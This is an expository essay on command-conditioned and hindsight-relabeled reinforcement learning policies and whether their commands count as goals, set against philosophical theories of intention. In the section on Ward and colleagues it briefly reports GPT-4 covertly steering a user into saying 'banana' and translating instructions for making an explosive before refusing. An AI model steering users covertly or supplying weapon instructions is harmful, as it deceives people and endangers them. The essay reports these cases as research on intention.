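# Command-Conditioned and Hindsight-Relabeled Policies as Goal-Following Systems

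## How a policy is trained to follow commands

A command-conditioned policy is a rule for choosing actions that takes a description of a desired outcome, the command, as one of its inputs. The command may be an amount of reward to collect within a given number of steps, or a place for a robot arm to reach. The rule is usually a neural network. Its designers train it on records of its own earlier behavior, labeling the actions in each record with the result that actually followed, as though that result had been the command. These methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn to act from rewards.

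These policies raise a question in the philosophy of action because their input looks much like a goal. A person who intends to be at the station by nine has a representation of that outcome, which guides what she does. A command-conditioned policy also receives a representation of an outcome, and its actions vary with it. How far the likeness goes depends in part on how the policy learned to respond to commands.

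### Reward as a prediction and reward as an input

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position and speed of a landing spacecraft. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. A policy is the rule that picks the action in each state. Many policies are probabilistic, which means they assign a probability to every available action and the agent draws one. A complete run is an episode, and the recorded sequence of its states, actions and rewards is a trajectory. The return is the total reward over a stretch of a trajectory, and the horizon is the number of steps allowed for reaching an outcome.

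A reward grades the action the agent took but does not show which other action would have been better. Supervised learning is easier because the learner has a correct output for every input (for instance, the name of the animal in each photograph), and a training program adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match. Researchers have long wanted to bring the stability of supervised learning to problems of action, but nobody has the correct actions to train on. In *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) cite Barto and Dietterich's 2004 conclusion that there is in general no way to convert an entire reinforcement learning problem into a supervised one.

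Value-based methods have no correct answers to learn from, so they learn to predict reward instead. They estimate the action-value function $Q(s, a)$, which is the average return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. If the right-hand path at a maze junction reaches the exit sooner, a good estimate of $Q$ is higher for "right" than for "left", and the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, corrects each estimate by comparing it with the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state. This is called bootstrapping. Because every correction shifts the targets of other corrections, learning can become unstable with large neural networks and data from older policies.

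A value-based agent predicts the return of each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed reversing this, so that the network receives a return as a command and outputs an action. This reversal gives upside-down reinforcement learning (UDRL) its name. *Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators* (2025) describes UDRL as learning a mapping from state and command to action, whereas value-based methods learn a mapping from state and action to value. The two also use different kinds of return, since $Q$ is the average return over possible futures, while a UDRL network learns from returns that the agent actually collected.

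### Upside-down reinforcement learning, step by step

In Srivastava and colleagues' version, training begins with a few episodes of random actions. The program stores the resulting trajectories in a replay buffer. It then draws a trajectory from the buffer, picks two moments $t_1$ and $t_2$ in it, and takes the segment between them. It computes the segment's length, $t_2 - t_1$, and the sum of the rewards within it.

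Hindsight relabeling replaces a trajectory's original command with one that describes what the trajectory achieved. Suppose a simulated lander fired its left engine at step 40 and collected 30 points over the next 25 steps. The training example pairs the input "state at step 40; 30 points in 25 steps" with the output "fire the left engine". Creating this example doesn't require knowing what command, if any, the lander was following at step 40, or whether firing was wise. The lander did get 30 points in 25 steps from that state, so its action at step 40 can serve as the correct answer for supervised learning.

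Any two moments in a trajectory define a segment, so a run of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million such examples, as Schmidhuber points out. Srivastava and colleagues used far fewer in their experiments. They sampled only trailing segments, those that run to the end of the episode. This suits tasks scored on total return and leaves the network fewer kinds of command to learn.

What the network approximates has an exact definition. The UDRL name for it is the behavior function. Let $S$ be the current state, $A$ the next action, and $R_{d_h}$ the return over the next $d_h$ steps. For a desired return $d_r$ and a desired horizon $d_h$,

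$$B(a, s, d_r, d_h) = P(A = a \mid S = s,\ R_{d_h} = d_r).$$

In words: among the occasions on which an agent in state $s$ went on to collect exactly $d_r$ in $d_h$ steps, $B$ is the proportion on which it began with action $a$. The probabilities are relative to whatever policy produced the behavior. Where states and actions are few enough to list, counting segments gives the estimate:

$$B(a, s, d_r, d_h) = \frac{N_a(s, d_r, d_h)}{N(s, d_r, d_h)}.$$

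The denominator is the number of recorded segments that start in $s$, last $d_h$ steps and total $d_r$. The numerator is the number of those segments whose first action is $a$.

Srivastava and colleagues illustrate this with a world of four states. From $s_0$ the agent can take action $a_1$, which leads to $s_1$ and pays 2, or action $a_2$, which leads to $s_2$ and pays 1. From $s_1$ there is only $a_3$, which leads to $s_3$ and costs 1, a reward of −1. Episodes start in $s_0$ or $s_1$ and end in $s_2$ or $s_3$, so just three different trajectories exist. Cutting them into segments and counting gives the whole behavior function:

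| State | Command | Action |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | a return of 2 in one step | $a_1$ |
| $s_0$ | a return of 1 in one step | $a_2$ |
| $s_0$ | a return of 1 in two steps | $a_1$ |
| $s_1$ | a return of −1 in one step | $a_3$ |

The second and third rows have the same state and desired return but different time limits. A return of 1 in one step requires $a_2$, while a return of 1 in two steps requires $a_1$, because the two-step path earns 2 and then loses 1. A policy without a command input could not distinguish these cases, since it would receive only $s_0$ in both.

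Each entry in the table names a single action only because each command here can be fulfilled in only one way. If $a_2$ also gave a reward of 2, two recorded segments would match "return 2 in one step", and the count would give $a_1$ and $a_2$ a probability of one half each. Schmidhuber describes a similar case from a video game, where two equally long paths pass an obstacle on the left and on the right. The network may learn to go left with a probability of 50 percent at the fork, and then to continue with high probability along whichever path it is on.

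However, the split is even only if the policy that produced the data took both paths equally often. By Bayes' rule, $B$ is proportional to the probability of the desired return after action $a$, multiplied by how often that policy took $a$ in that state. If both paths at the fork are certain to succeed but the earlier policy went left nine times in ten, the behavior function gives "left" a probability of 0.9, even though the right path is just as good. An action that no recorded trajectory contains gets a probability of zero, however well it might have worked.

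Counting also fails for commands that have never occurred in the data. Nothing in the four-state world ever produced a return of 3, so for that command the denominator is zero and the fraction is undefined. This is normal in any environment of realistic size, where the exact combination of state, return and horizon has almost never occurred before. Srivastava and colleagues therefore train a neural network to approximate $B$ by reducing the mismatch between its action probabilities and the actions in the relabeled examples. The network produces action probabilities for every command, including new ones, and its designers hope that these generalize sensibly. In their example, an agent that has hit a ball a few times at different speeds should be able to work out that a higher speed takes a harder hit.

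When Srivastava and colleagues simply concatenated the command and the state into one input, the results were very inconsistent from run to run. They did better with architectures in which the outputs of some units set the strength of other connections, which makes the command hard to ignore. The policy's sensitivity to commands therefore depended partly on the architecture, not just on the training objective.

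### Acting on a command

To run the policy, someone supplies a starting command, such as 200 points in 300 steps. The network receives the state and the command and outputs action probabilities. The agent samples an action from these, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The surrounding program then subtracts the reward from the desired return and one step from the horizon. If the first action earned 5 points, the next command is 195 points in 299 steps. The cycle repeats until the episode ends.

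The four-state world shows why the update matters. Suppose the agent starts in $s_0$ with a command for a return of 1 in two steps. The third row of the table gives $a_1$, which yields a reward of 2 and leads to $s_1$. Subtracting that reward leaves a desired return of −1 in one step, which matches the fourth row and gives $a_3$. This action yields a reward of −1, so the agent finishes with the commanded return of 1. Without the update, the agent would have reached $s_1$ still with a command for a return of 1 in two steps, and the table has no row for that command in $s_1$.

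The subtraction in this loop is a line of arithmetic that the designers wrote outside the network, which receives each revised command as a new input. With the command held fixed, the behavior function is an ordinary policy. Because the command changes at every step, the agent in effect switches policies as it goes. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) similarly describes the ideal for a related model as a family of policies indexed by the target return.

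Subtracting a negative reward raises the desired return, so a run of losses can push it above anything the environment offers. To prevent this, Srivastava and colleagues capped the desired return at an estimate of the achievable maximum when evaluating their agents. They also kept the horizon from falling below one step. Among common benchmarks, they saw desired returns climb too high only on LunarLander, a simulated landing task.

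### Where the commands come from during training

Training on random behavior doesn't by itself make an agent skilled, because the network learns only to reproduce the results of that behavior when commanded to. UDRL improves the agent by repeatedly training the network on the buffer, issuing new commands, and adding the resulting trajectories to the buffer.

Srivastava and colleagues choose exploratory commands to raise returns from one round to the next. They select a fixed number of the best episodes in the buffer and set the desired horizon to the average length of those episodes. They draw the desired return at random between the selected episodes' average return and one standard deviation above it. If the best episodes average 180 points with a standard deviation of 20, the new commands specify returns between 180 and 200. Some attempts will fall short, and relabeling turns those into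 accurate examples of lower returns. Others, helped by chance or by the network's generalization, will exceed the best return so far and become the basis for the next round of commands.

The buffer is also biased, because it keeps only the trajectories with the highest returns so far. Commands for low returns become less reliable as a result, since the network was trained on examples of them only early on. The system's tendency to seek high reward therefore comes from the choice of data and commands. The training objective does not depend on whether a result is good or bad, only on the probability the network assigns to the action that went with each result.

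Commands need not specify exact amounts. Schmidhuber describes a variant with an extra input meaning "more than". To train it, the designer relabels a segment that earned, say, 40 points as one that earned more than 20, 30 or 35. Other inputs can specify a final state to reach alongside the reward. *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (Arulkumaran, Ashley and colleagues, 2022) shows that UDRL covers several older methods, depending on what the command contains. With an empty command, UDRL reduces to behavioral cloning, the imitation of recorded actions. Adding a goal to the return and horizon gives a goal-conditioned system.

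### Places instead of points

Goal-conditioned supervised learning, or GCSL, applies the same relabeling idea to tasks of reaching a state. Its source is Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a goal state from a set of goals that the designer wants the agent to reach.
2. Run the current policy with that goal as its command, and record the trajectory.
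3. Relabel. For a state $s_t$ at time $t$ and a later state $s_{t+h}$, record the action $a_t$ as the right one for the command "be in $s_{t+h}$ after $h$ steps".
4. Train the policy to imitate the actions in all the relabeled examples collected so far, and start again.

Suppose a robot arm is commanded to push a block to the left edge of a table but pushes it to the right edge. The trajectory fails the command, but it still demonstrates how to get a block to the right edge, and GCSL uses it as a demonstration of that. A trajectory through 50 states contains 1,225 pairs of an earlier and a later state, and each pair demonstrates how to get from the earlier state to the later one. GCSL learns from every trajectory, unlike the UDRL agents of Srivastava and colleagues, which learn from their best episodes.

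The claim that every trajectory is a good demonstration rests on a particular standard of success. Ghosh and colleagues define the objective as the probability of being in the goal state at the end of the episode,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\left[P(s_T = g)\right],$$

where $T$ is the last step and the average runs over goals $g$. Nothing here rewards speed. An arm that wanders about for 49 steps and arrives at the door handle on the fiftieth has done as well as possible at being there on the fiftieth. By the standard of the shortest path the same trajectory would be a bad example, and relabeling would teach the policy to dawdle. For their own standard Ghosh and colleagues prove that the procedure optimizes a lower bound on the objective. They also show that in an environment without chance, given data in which every action has some probability of appearing, the policy that best fits the relabeled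 examples is also the best at reaching goals.

Hindsight experience replay came earlier and relabels for a different purpose. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) introduces the method with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard learner would conclude only that the shot failed, but one could also conclude that it would have scored if the net had been further to the right. The method stores every step of an episode with its original goal and again with a goal that the episode achieved, recomputing the reward for the new goal. The reward is typically −1 for each step on which the goal is not yet met and 0 once it is.

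Their simplest experiment shows how much the extra copy helps. The state is a row of $n$ bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent must turn a random starting row into a random target row. With more than 40 bits, an agent exploring without relabeling almost never reaches the target, so its reward is almost always −1. A standard deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning, solved the task only up to 13 bits. With hindsight relabeling, the same method solved it up to 50 bits.

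The relabeled steps still train a $Q$-function, now with the goal as an additional input, and the agent still uses it to choose actions. Suppose an episode wandered before reaching the relabeled goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues' agent receives a reward of −1 for every wasted step, so the estimated value of the wandering action falls below that of a direct one, once the data contain both. GCSL doesn't estimate values, so it treats the wandering action as correct for that goal and that number of steps, and imitates it.

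### The family and its history

The idea of learning about one goal while pursuing another goes back at least to *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993), which presented a relative of Q-learning for goals that change from one moment to the next. Andrychowicz and colleagues applied relabeling to deep neural networks in 2017. In 2019, the UDRL papers and GCSL dropped the value function and used supervised learning alone. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) then treated the problem as sequence prediction, using a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. The model reads the recent history as a sequence of returns-to-go (the reward still to come), states and actions, and predicts the next action. It learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories and does not issue itself new commands during training. In use, the target return falls by each reward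 received, as in UDRL. *Decision Titan* (2026) is a more recent variant with a longer memory.

*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) describes most of these methods in one formal framework. It treats a command, which is a pair of a goal and a horizon, as part of the state. The goal can also be a desired return if the state includes a running total of reward. In this framework, GCSL is a restricted form of UDRL that handles only states to reach and gives every task the same horizon, and Decision Transformer corresponds to roughly one round of the UDRL loop. With the command included in the state, the agent would earn a reward of 1 if the goal holds when the horizon runs out and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is the probability that it fulfills the command.

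UDRL and GCSL relabel trajectories in the same way whether or not they met their commands, and then count them all as successes, rather than training the agent directly on that reward for obedience. No training step penalizes the policy for missing a command, yet Štrupl and colleagues prove that repeating the process leads to the best possible command-following in deterministic environments. The guarantee does not extend to stochastic ones.

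When the agent in the four-state world takes $a_3$ and loses a point, its behavior can be described in two ways. The first is that the agent accepts the loss because of the command. It had earned 2 when the command was for 1, so the desired outcome, updated along the way, called for giving back the surplus point. The second is that the current input matches the last row of a four-row table, compiled from what followed what in three past trajectories. Both descriptions give the same numbers, so the numbers don't settle whether the command guides the action or the mapping merely happens to satisfy it.

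## What an intention does that a satisfied instruction need not

A person can do what she intends without acting on her intention. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), someone intends to skip breakfast but skips it only because she forgets about it, so she doesn't skip it intentionally. Similarly, a command can match the result that follows it without having guided the behavior that produced it. Philosophers of action have long asked what guidance requires beyond such a match, usually by comparing what people do with what merely happens to them.

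### Three forms of intention

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) introduces the subject under three headings: intention for the future, the intention with which someone acts, and intentional action. A woman who means to paint her kitchen next weekend has an intention for the future, even if she hasn't bought the paint. On the day, she pushes the table into the hall with the intention of clearing the floor. Pushing the table is an intentional action, but scratching the door frame with it without noticing is not.

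Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The question applies if the agent can give a reason or answers "for no particular reason", but not if she answers that she didn't know she was doing it, as the woman would say about the scratch.

One of Anscombe's examples is a man working a pump handle. By moving his arm he pumps water, and by pumping he fills the supply of a house. The water contains poison, so he also poisons the people inside. If he wants them dead, he does each of these things with the intention of doing the next. If he knows about the poison but is only doing his job, Anscombe holds that "I didn't care about that" is not the kind of answer that makes the poisoning intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention instead counts him as poisoning them intentionally, although he does not intend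 to. On either view, a person can know that an outcome will follow from what he does and still not intend it.

Philosophers also disagree about which of the three forms explains the others. Donald Davidson at first thought that stating the intention with which someone acts only redescribes the action in terms of a desire and a belief. He later saw that this leaves out intention for the future, since someone can intend to write a book review before she has opened the book, when there is no action yet to redescribe. Most philosophers since then have treated intention as a mental state and used it to explain intentional action. Michael Thompson and others who follow Anscombe say instead that someone who intends to do something is already doing it, however little she has done so far. This works less well for a conditional intention, such as an intention to read tonight if there is nothing on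 the radio, because it is hard to say what the person is already doing.

### Why causing the right result is not enough

If intentions and desires are mental states, the obvious proposal is that an action is intentional when such states cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls one version the standard theory, on which something is an intentional action if the right mental states cause it in the right way. The right states are those that make the action reasonable from the agent's point of view, such as wanting the light on and believing that the switch will turn it on.

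The words "in the right way" are meant to exclude cases like Davidson's climber. The climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his hold would achieve that. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens. His want and his belief caused the movement that would satisfy the want, and they would have been his reasons for it if he had chosen it, but he did not choose it and did not let go intentionally.

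The problem remains if we replace the want with an intention. In the version in the entry on agency, the climber already intends to loosen his grip, and this intention unnerves him. Requiring a short path from the mental state to the movement doesn't help either, since ordinary actions also depend on many intermediate events in nerves and muscles.

Sometimes the causal path from intention to result goes wrong outside the body. A nephew drives to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. A causal theorist can deal with this by requiring events to go roughly as the agent planned. The climber's case is harder because a person normally loosens their grip directly, without doing something else first, so there are no planned steps for events to depart from.

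Harry Frankfurt proposed looking at what happens during the movement instead of at what caused it. Di Nucci (2013) quotes and defends his account in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*. Frankfurt calls behavior purposive when its course is open to adjustments that compensate for interference, and whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. If a gust pushes a car to the left and the driver steers back, the gust explains the swerve but not the steering.

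Guidance does not require the adjustments to occur. In Frankfurt's example, a car coasts downhill and the driver, satisfied with its speed and direction, never touches the controls. The car still moves under his guidance because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so. Guidance therefore depends partly on what would have happened if something had gone wrong, so a recording of the drive could look the same whether the driver was guiding the car or asleep.

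Purposive movement isn't always action. A pupil widens in dim light and narrows in bright light, but a mechanism in the eye makes these adjustments, not the person. Frankfurt extends guidance beyond human beings to animals such as a spider, which directs its own legs as it walks across a table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a low-level type of active doing.

Di Nucci argues that the climber's case troubles people because the climber has lost control, and that control must therefore be part of what makes something an action. Causal theorists reply that an intention can supply this control if it keeps guiding the movement after starting it. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, for instance, require the agent to be following a plan contained in the intention, but Di Nucci thinks deviant cases can still arise under that condition. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) also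 criticizes recent versions of Frankfurt's account and favors Anscombe's approach. Di Nucci and the causalists he criticizes disagree about whether guidance reduces to causation by mental states, but they agree that the connection has to hold while the person is acting.

### Following a rule and conforming to one

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a closely related problem in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the difference between following a rule and merely conforming to it. For example, a driver stuck behind a tractor conforms to the speed limit but is not following it, since the tractor would have held her to the same speed whatever the limit was. A driver who follows the limit checks the signs, slows down when she notices she is speeding, and regards the speeding as her mistake.

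Wittgenstein's example is a pupil who learns to write out number series. The teacher tells him to keep adding 2, and he does so correctly up to 1,000. Then he writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 conforms to "add 2", but it conforms equally well to "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that", and to any number of other rules that diverge later. His correct answers therefore do not determine which rule he was following, or whether he was following one at all.

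We can't identify the rule a person is following just by describing how he would continue, because he may be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry a digit in long sums is still trying to add, and gets the sums wrong. A description of what she would write does not distinguish her correct answers from her errors.

This is the closest older version of the question about command-conditioned policies. A policy is also trained on a finite set of examples, so its actions can agree with every command in that set even if it has learned a different mapping than its designers intended.

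### How an intention differs from a desire

A desire can guide someone as she acts, so guidance alone does not distinguish intentions from desires. In a 1987 book, Michael Bratman argued that intention is a distinct attitude that cannot be reduced to any combination of desire and belief.

Suppose a man is deciding how to get to his sister's wedding. He would rather take the train than the bus, but even his strongest preference leaves the matter open. Once he intends to take the train, he has settled it. He stops checking bus timetables and won't start again without a new reason. His plan is still partial, so as the day approaches he has to work out which train to catch and how to reach the station. The plan also rules out others, such as lending his sister's present to a friend until the evening.

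In Davidson's later theory, an intention is an unconditional judgment that an action is desirable. Bratman argued that this theory leaves out the role of intentions in planning. One of his objections starts from the fact that a person can choose between two equally good options while knowing that neither is better. If intending an option meant judging it better than the rest, she could not intend either. If it meant only judging it no worse than the rest, she could intend both at once, even knowing that she can't do both. Bratman considers that irrational, so neither judgment can be the intention.

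He also denies that intentions work by adding one more reason to weigh against others. That would make them too weak, because a person who intends an end and sees that some means is necessary must either intend the means or give up the end. It would also make them too strong, because a foolish decision could create the extra reason that tips the balance in its own favor. He justifies the habit of sticking to intentions by its long-term benefits. It lets people decide in advance for moments when they will have no time to think or will think badly, and coordinate with others and with their own later selves.

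Not everyone accepts this. Some philosophers still hope to reduce intention to desire and belief. Others, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, deny that intentions are subject to special demands of consistency beyond the reasons for acting one way or another. Bratman's view also has a cost, which he accepts. Suppose a player aims at two targets at once, knowing that the game will end as soon as she hits either. If she intended to hit each of them, her intentions could not both succeed given what she believes. Bratman concludes that she intends only to try for each, and that a "guiding desire" directs her aim. Hugh McCann objects that this adds states that closely resemble intentions. If Bratman is right, though, a state can steer behavior toward an outcome without being an intention to bring it about.

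### Five roles of an intention

These theories suggest that an intention plays five roles in ordinary human cases. It affects what the agent does, sets a standard that the action can fail to meet, draws on knowledge of how to carry it out, persists over time, and belongs to the agent.

A man who means to post a letter on his way to work turns left at a corner where he usually turns right. Without the intention he would have turned right, so the intention makes a difference to what he does. The standard theory requires this difference to be causal. Anscombe and philosophers who treat acting for a purpose as basic reject that requirement, although they too explain the left turn by what the man is trying to do. Frankfurt requires the agent to be ready to intervene and correct the movement if something disturbs it.

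An intention sets a standard that the action can fail to meet. If a woman intends to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turn, the fault is in her walking and not in her intention, whereas a belief that fails to match the world is itself at fault. Philosophers now call this contrast direction of fit, as Thompson (1998) mentions in *Intention* when explaining Anscombe. Davidson and Bratman both treat intention as an attitude in favor of doing something, which gives it this standard. The wrong turn is awkward for the view that intending is being under way with an action, since she can no longer complete a walk by the shortest route. We seem to need an intention separate from her walk to say what the walk is still aimed at.

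Someone who flips a switch to light the room must believe that flipping it will do so. For Davidson, this belief is part of the reason that causes the action. For Anscombe, a person cannot be doing one thing in order to achieve another while accepting that the first won't lead to the second. For Bratman, intentions pose problems that can be solved only with beliefs about means. The belief may be mistaken, and it need not involve conscious reasoning. Anscombe also has a more disputed requirement, that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it.

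How much knowledge this takes is a matter of degree. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, imagines a bee that keeps trying to reach nectar despite ample evidence that a barrier blocks its way, and a cat that stops stalking a pigeon when a large dog approaches. She requires an intentional agent to have some flexibility when it meets obstacles and some ability to revise its information. Her cat meets these requirements, but her bee doesn't. Unlike a child, the cat can't treat the dog as a reason to retreat or choose between options that it recognizes as options. O'Brien thinks those abilities distinguish special kinds of intentional agent, so she still counts the cat as an intentional agent without them.

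Persistence matters most in Bratman's theory. A woman buys flour and eggs intending to bake, and turns on the oven the following week. Her intention has to last through the days between, when she is doing nothing about it, and withstand idle second thoughts. A judgment that baking would be desirable might also last because she remembers it, but the judgment itself would not discourage her from reopening the question. The guidance in Frankfurt's theory needs to last only as long as the movement it guides. Even for Bratman, some intentional actions are spontaneous and need no earlier plan, so persistence is necessary for intentions about the future but not for every intentional act.

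The theories differ most on the last role. A courier who delivers an envelope containing a signed contract aims to deliver the envelope. Completing the sale is the sender's aim, even though the courier brings it about. Ferrero, in *Action*, treats it as uncontroversial that an action originates in its agent, who has some direct control over it. O'Brien asks for some independence from desires that nature or a designer has supplied, and she argues that chance cannot provide all that is missing. She imagines a computer with a built-in state resembling a desire, which has an 80 percent chance of being suppressed whenever the computer is in a certain informational state. The designer does not directly determine what the computer does on a given occasion, but it still isn't clear that the computer is in control.

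Some accounts of fully human agency require more. In a 1971 paper, Frankfurt proposed that people identify with a desire when they want to have it and want it to move them. David Velleman objected to the standard theory because a person can disown the attitudes that cause her action. He concluded that only a desire to act in accordance with reasons could play the part of the agent. Bratman gives that role to lasting policies about which desires to count as reasons. Mele replies that a desire cannot be the agent, since agents deliberate and decide, and desires do neither. On his view, the agent is the human being who acts, and a person who acts on a desire she disowns has still acted. If he is right, the stronger kinds of ownership are necessary for self-government but not for intentional action.

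For a command-conditioned policy, each role suggests a test:

| Role | What would test it |
|---|---|
| The state makes a difference | Change the command while keeping the situation fixed, and see whether the actions and results change to match. |
| It sets a standard | Make the outcome depart from the command, and see whether the system corrects its actions or merely changes the command. |
| It draws on knowledge of means | Change the environment so that a familiar action no longer leads to the outcome, and see whether the policy finds another that does. |
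| It persists | Withdraw the command partway through a run, and see whether the policy keeps working toward the outcome. |
| It belongs to the agent | Trace where the commands come from, and see whether the system can choose, revise or reject them. |

A system that failed some of these tests might still be a simpler kind of agent. Some philosophers hold that in much human activity, such as driving a familiar route or improvising in a jazz band, people respond directly to features of the situation without mentally representing a goal. Defenders of the standard theory answer that such skills usually serve longer-term intentions, such as the driver's intention to get to work.

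In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed an account of "minimal agency" that does not require an agent to represent a goal. As the entry on agency explains, a minimal agent is a unified entity, distinct from its environment, that regulates its exchanges with that environment according to some goal or norm. Bacteria qualify because they act to keep themselves alive. The account does not require knowledge of means or lasting plans, but it is stricter about the goal being the agent's own, since the goal must come from the organism maintaining itself through metabolism. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that artificial systems do not yet have even minimal agency.

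Daniel Dennett's position is more permissive. He holds that explaining a system's behavior by beliefs and desires is appropriate whenever doing so predicts the behavior successfully, and that there is no further question about whether the system has the right internal states. Most defenders of the standard theory think this further question exists, so they would not accept good predictions alone as proof of an intention.

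## The view that the command works as the system's goal

On one common view in philosophy, a state counts as a goal because of what it does. A woman who wants to reach the station turns left at the corner because that way leads there. If she decides to go to the library instead, she turns right. Her goal determines her actions through the outcome it specifies. Functionalists, who define mental states by the roles they play, hold that it makes no difference whether neurons or electronic circuits fill this role.

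By that standard, a command looks like a goal. In the four-state world, changing only the time limit in the command changes the action a policy takes in $s_0$. The command does this by specifying an outcome that only one of the actions leads to. A functionalist can conclude that the command is the system's goal, even though it is only a pair of numbers.

Two variants of upside-down reinforcement learning help show what this view counts as a goal. Schmidhuber describes a recurrent network, one that carries information forward from step to step, which receives its command only at the start of a trial and learns to keep it in memory. The state that functions as the goal is then inside the network. He also proposes training a smaller network to copy the successful behavior without any command input. The small network might act exactly as the large one did on its one task, but a functionalist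 would say it lacks the goal, because it has no state that someone could change to make it pursue a different outcome.

Srivastava and colleagues claim less than this. They say that the aim of learning in UDRL is to follow commands rather than to maximize expected return, and they use "following a command" to mean taking actions that can fulfill it. Experiments can measure how well a policy does this. The claim that the system also aims at what the command specifies is a philosophical thesis, which they neither state nor need. That thesis could be false even if a policy had obeyed every command it ever received, just as Wittgenstein's pupil wrote the right numbers up to 1,000 but may not have been following the rule "add 2".

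### Acting in order to cause an outcome

A stricter test is to consider what an agent would do if the outcome were going to happen anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) base their definition of intention on this idea in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. For example, Alice waters her plants, and they grow. If they were certain to grow without her, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. More exactly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

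To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose growth is worth 5 to Alice and the effort of watering subtracts 1. Watering then gives her 4, and staying indoors gives her 0. If we guarantee growth, staying indoors gives her 5, so she has no reason to water. Watering also wets her shoes, which she doesn't mind. If we guarantee wet shoes instead, staying indoors still gives her 0 and she still prefers to water, so the wet shoes are a side effect.

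In symbols, let $\pi$ be the policy the agent follows, $\hat{\pi}$ an alternative, $U$ the agent's total utility and $Y$ a set of outcomes. The central condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_\pi}].$$

The right-hand side is the expected utility of the alternative when the outcomes in $Y$ keep the values they would have had under $\pi$. $Y$ must also be as small as possible, which excludes the wet shoes. It can contain several outcomes because people often act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, and would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits.

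Ward and colleagues calculate all this in a structural causal influence model, a diagram of causes and effects in which the modeler marks some variables as the agent's decisions and others as its utility. When the diagram is used to judge intentions, it normally represents the agent's own beliefs. This lets them handle the case of the nephew who accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. The nephew believes the pedestrian and his uncle are two different people, so he doesn't intend the death he causes.

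A neural network's beliefs are hard to examine, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioral test for intention, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it still continued to the end of the level, so by this test it had not intended to get the coin. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it, so it counts as having intended to get the coin.

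Their demonstration with the language model GPT-4 is closer to a command-conditioned policy, because the goal is given as an input. They instructed the model to make a user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, the model hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but continued if the user had mentioned an apple instead.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioral version agrees with the original definition for an agent that maximizes expected utility under every change to its environment and switches policy only to gain utility. For other systems, they acknowledge, it can ascribe an intention to almost anything that adapts, and an intervention meant to guarantee an outcome can also change other things. For example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already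 knew how to make it. Taken literally, the behavioral version implies that the model had intended him to learn how. A likelier explanation, which Ward and colleagues consider, is that the added sentence changed what the model recognized in the text.

### A command for 10 points in five steps

This example extends Ward and colleagues' definition to UDRL, which they did not examine. Suppose an agent has a command for a return of 10 in five steps and receives a reward of 10 at the first step. The program around the network subtracts that reward, leaving a command for a return of 0 in four steps. The network now favors actions that began recorded segments with a total reward of 0, and the agent stops pursuing reward. So far, the agent resembles Alice when she puts away her watering can.

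Alice would be happy if her plants grew a little more than she had hoped. The agent, however, is commanded to score exactly 0. If a 3-point bonus lies in its path, a well-trained network steers the agent around it, because a segment that includes the bonus totals 3. If the agent picks up the bonus by accident, the command for the remaining steps becomes −3, and the network favors actions that lose points.

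A total of exactly 10 is an odd goal but a possible one, so this doesn't count against the view. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) mentions recent work on agents whose goal is to keep a return within a certain range. An agent that wants exactly 10 can still overshoot after an early reward of 10, and it is sensible for it to avoid the bonus. The command can work as a goal here, though not the goal that most people would express by asking for 10 points.

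Schmidhuber's "more than" commands are a way to repair this. Suppose the command is for more than 9 points in five steps. After the reward of 10, subtraction leaves "more than −1 in four steps". If the environment has no negative rewards, every possible continuation satisfies that command, with or without the bonus. As at the fork with two certain paths, the behavior function then reduces to how often the earlier policy took each action:

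$$B(a, s, \text{more than } {-1}, 4) = P(A = a \mid S = s).$$

The command no longer favors any action, so the agent falls back on behavior that was common in its training data. If the buffer kept only high-scoring episodes, the agent may keep collecting points because the earlier policy usually did.

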